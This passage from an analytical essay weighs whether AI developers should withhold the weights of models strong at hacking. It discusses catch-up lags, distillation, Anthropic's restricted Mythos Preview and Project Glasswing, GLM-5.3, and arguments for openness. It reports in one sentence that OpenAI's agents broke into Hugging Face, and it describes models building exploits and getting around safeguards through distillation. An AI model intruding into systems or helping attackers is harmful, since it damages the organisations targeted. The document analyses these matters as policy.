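The table, read from the bottom up, also shows how much persuading rivals to hold back lengthens the expected wait. With four rivals, persuading one adds only two weeks, persuading a second adds another month, and persuading a third adds three more months. One developer's restraint therefore lengthens the wait more when fewer others are publishing.

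A large model takes months to train, so real developers don't finish at random moments. If all four rivals needed exactly six months, the wait would be six months, the same as with one rival. With four real rivals, the wait is probably between six weeks and six months.

History suggests that extra rivals shorten the wait by less than the formula predicts. Meta had few competitors near the front of the open tier in early 2024, while at least four Chinese companies were competing there by 2026. If those companies were independent and each was as fast as Meta had been, the lag should have shrunk to a fraction of what it was. But Epoch AI's two estimates of the average lag hardly differ. Catching up may have become harder for every company. They may also all be waiting for the same new closed model to learn from.

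### Rivals that learn from the restrained developer

A rival that copies a developer's models depends on that developer for some of its progress. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry thought GLM-5.2 might be a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.2, did not respond to the allegation. If it is true, OpenAI and Anthropic shortened their own lead by selling access to their models, even though they did not release the weights. A closed developer that wants to delay rivals as long as possible has to limit who can use its models, in addition to withholding the weights.

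Publishing weights helps rivals more than selling access does. Rivals can train the model further, or use the exact probabilities it gives to every possible next token, which an online service usually hides. An open leader that withholds a model denies its rivals that help. The 32 days for Kimi K3 may therefore be too short, because Z.ai could have learned from Kimi K3's weights before it published GLM-5.3. The effect was probably small, since Z.ai announced its model only 18 days after those weights came out.

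Distillation may also transfer some skills better than others, which The Decoder raised as a possible explanation for Kimi K3's weakness at exploits. A student model can learn only from its teacher's answers, and developers of closed models block many requests for exploits. If this explains the weakness, safeguards on a closed service slow down rival developers as well as criminals.

### Equal scores, unequal effects

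Kimi K3's general scores were close to those of leading closed models. But in July the British and American institutes found that it did not run code of its choice, the most serious outcome, in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in an average of 20 tasks.

Lambert finds that Western models tend to attract more users than equally good Chinese ones, so Meta's release of Muse Spark Open probably gave a capable model to companies that would not have used Kimi K3. Withholding it would have changed what those companies could do, but a determined attacker could still have downloaded Kimi K3.

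The case for restraint can be weaker when the developer holding back is more careful than its rivals. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dangerous biology tasks that the safety non-profit SaferAI gave it. If Meta's extra safety training works, Muse Spark Open is more likely than GLM-5.2 to refuse a bored teenager who won't retrain the model. A criminal group can use either model and remove any refusals.

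### Whether restraint spreads

One company's decision may also change what others do. Z.ai's two-week delay came four months after Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, and Z.ai's access programme for security partners resembled Anthropic's. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly giving safety as the reason for delaying weights. That December, DeepSeek drafted its own conditions for withholding weights.

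Z.ai's delay was only two weeks. Its timing fits the idea that Anthropic's example mattered, but Z.ai had other reasons to be cautious, including the threat of American restrictions on open models. Anthropic may also have encouraged competition by announcing that Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general sale. Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find software flaws and advertised that it beat Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on one test.

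### Claude Mythos Preview as a test

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave access only to about 50 organisations, through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Anthropic doesn't publish its models' weights, so the unusual part of its decision was restricting the online service.

The general public had to wait 63 days for a model of the same class, until Anthropic began selling Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 only 16 days after the Mythos announcement, but it was not a full substitute. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking tests and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead.

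Those tests mostly measure exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into an attack. Epoch found much less evidence of an advance in discovering flaws, which matters for judging what Project Glasswing achieved.

Some partners used the time well. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as an older Claude model had found in a comparable scan of Firefox 148, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found about 2,000 bugs in its critical systems, 400 of them rated high or critical. The security company Palo Alto Networks said models of this kind, including OpenAI's, had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks.

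On 22 May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) put the total at more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more participants on 2 June. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), by October the company was reporting at least 129,000 verified flaws from partners' work between April and July. Anthropic based that number on a survey of only some partners, so the true total may be higher, but outsiders can't check most of the reported flaws.

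Finding a flaw helps only if somebody fixes it. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects, which had confirmed fixes for 97 of them, or 6%, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. Anthropic said the difficulty had moved from finding flaws to verifying, reporting and patching them.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) argues that little had improved by November. Anthropic's public record then listed 37,966 findings in open-source software and 217 fixes, up only 15 since September. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws and has followed the project closely. Schneier had complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing was patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details.

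Both criticisms apply to the public part of the programme. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that the record omits flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own products and patch quietly. The record is probably incomplete even for open-source software, because VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, about twice the 217 listed fixes. Anthropic had also made only 7,349 of its findings public. The listed fixes are a small share of those, and comparing them with all of Anthropic's findings makes the share misleadingly smaller.

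VulnCheck adds that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 flaws, and takes this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. That doesn't follow, because successful defence would produce the same number. If a company fixes a flaw before criminals know about it, nobody should be exploiting it.

It is harder to say how much of this defensive work required Anthropic to restrict access to the model. Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free use of Anthropic's models, and Epoch thinks earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for an equally thorough search. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily audited data-transfer program, had already used several AI tools when Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. A developer could pay for a thorough search and then publish its model. The restriction itself kept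 a model much better at writing exploits away from attackers during the search.

Fasano and colleagues wrote on 29 September that open models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived", citing GLM-5.3 as an example. Anthropic would have gained 143 days, or almost five months, by keeping its weights private, counting from 7 April to 28 August.

Other evidence suggests that GLM-5.3 had not fully caught up. Barry judged it level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release gives January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, well below the 78.0% of Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as only modestly better at exploits than Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 narrowly beat Mythos 5 on CyberGym, by 84.5% to 83.8%, but that test involves triggering a flaw from a description, and Epoch suspects that leading models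 are already near the highest possible score.

GLM-5.3 therefore seems to have matched Anthropic's restricted model at confirming flaws, but not at building the hardest attacks. If neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor GLM-5.4 has closed that gap, the delay for building such attacks had reached almost eight months by early December and was still growing.

Attackers don't always need the hardest attacks. When Mozilla publishes a fix, it shows where the flaw was, and GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working exploits before users received the update. A fix that Mythos Preview helped write in June may have protected people by August, but one that reached the public code in September gave attackers with GLM-5.3 something to work from until users installed the new version. The time Anthropic gave defenders was most useful to organisations that could fix flaws and get updates to users quickly, and least useful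 to volunteer projects with a long queue of reports.

### The case for publishing anyway

Nathan Lambert argued in early October that the restriction on Mythos had mattered much less than people thought. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, quotes his original claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had become an open-weight model in April. He expected more attacks, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden change. His evidence was that the weights of GLM-5.3, which he considered equally dangerous, had been public for over a month and little seemed to have happened.

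But GLM-5.3 is weaker at exploits, and defenders had almost five months to prepare for it. Its quiet first month is poor evidence of what a stronger model would have done in April, when Mozilla and Cloudflare had not yet fixed their security flaws. There were also early signs of misuse elsewhere. In August, researchers at the security company Dream reported an automated attack on Taiwan's government that used open-source AI agents.

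Lambert became less sure after a wave of critical software flaws came to light in late October. He mostly stood by his view, but he was nervous and conceded that "fine" was the wrong word for an expensive period of adjustment. He also showed that some supporters of restraint had predicted worse. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, had said in April, for example, that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states "would be an actual disaster". The autumn's events don't settle the disagreement, because Anthropic never ran the experiment Lambert imagined.

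**Lost benefits.** Without open weights, users lose the privacy and freedom of having their own copy. AISI, which warns about misuse, says they also lose a version that no provider can change or withdraw, and that some safety research needs the weights. Open models can also be much cheaper. AISI estimated that the open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 on hacking tasks that both solved every time.

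Defenders sometimes need help that closed models refuse to give. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face investigated with GLM-5.2 because American closed models refused to help. Z.ai defended GLM-5.3 on the same grounds, saying that an open world must have "an open shield" as well as things to attack. It claimed that its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them of critical or high severity.

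Anthropic has responded by varying access by user. Since October, approved security teams have been able to apply for one of three access levels with fewer safeguards. In a test of Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 simulated attack tasks, the safeguards blocked the model on all 50 for ordinary users and on 46 for teams with defensive access. They blocked none for teams approved to attack systems with permission, and the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as without safeguards. A developer can't vary safeguards this way among people who download the same open-weight model.

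This answers much of the objection, but not all of it. A company in the middle of a break-in may not have time to apply, and a small one may not qualify, but either could use an open model without permission.

The size of this loss also depends on B. If a rival has already published a comparable model, defenders can use that one, so restraint neither deprives them of much nor protects them much. If no comparable model exists, restraint delays real benefits as well as real attacks, and the disagreement is about whether attackers or defenders would gain more from having the weights during the delay. The case for restraint was better for Mythos Preview than it would have been for Muse Spark Open, because giving selected defenders access to Mythos Preview provided them with much of the benefit without giving attackers the same tool.

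**Lost influence.** Alexandr Wang of Meta and the two House committees want developers to build on American models instead of Chinese ones. A company that withholds its weights gives up some control over the tools, default safeguards and technical habits that others adopt. Lambert likewise calls complicated licence terms an unnecessary strategic risk for developers trying to win users back.

But a company can gain this influence without publishing its most dangerous model. Qwen gained it largely through small models and OpenAI through gpt-oss, and Meta is trying to do the same with an older Muse Spark model. The argument therefore supports releasing useful models regularly more strongly than it supports releasing one that is far ahead of every open rival at hacking.

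It is becoming somewhat stronger as people use open models for long, independent tasks. Small models can't do these well, and Lambert says open agents became practical with GLM-5.2. A developer that publishes only modest models may lose the companies building agents even if it keeps hobbyists.

**Concentration of power.** Zuckerberg fears that a few institutions will control AI, and says that hopes of a benevolent "absolute power" have historically ended badly. Project Glasswing partly supports his worry, because Anthropic chose roughly 200 organisations for early protection and everyone else had to depend on those organisations' fixes.

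Rivals have so far published comparable models within a few months, so a developer that withholds its weights gets much less than the permanent control Zuckerberg has in mind. Publishing weights also spreads power unevenly, because few people can run a model as large as Kimi K3.

His argument is stronger against long-lasting restraint. If every leading developer withheld its best models for years, outsiders could neither examine those models nor compete with them. Restraint would also be most effective in that case, because no rival would be releasing comparable models. Giving independent institutes early access, and letting someone other than the developer choose which defenders get it, would reduce the developers' power without giving attackers the weights.
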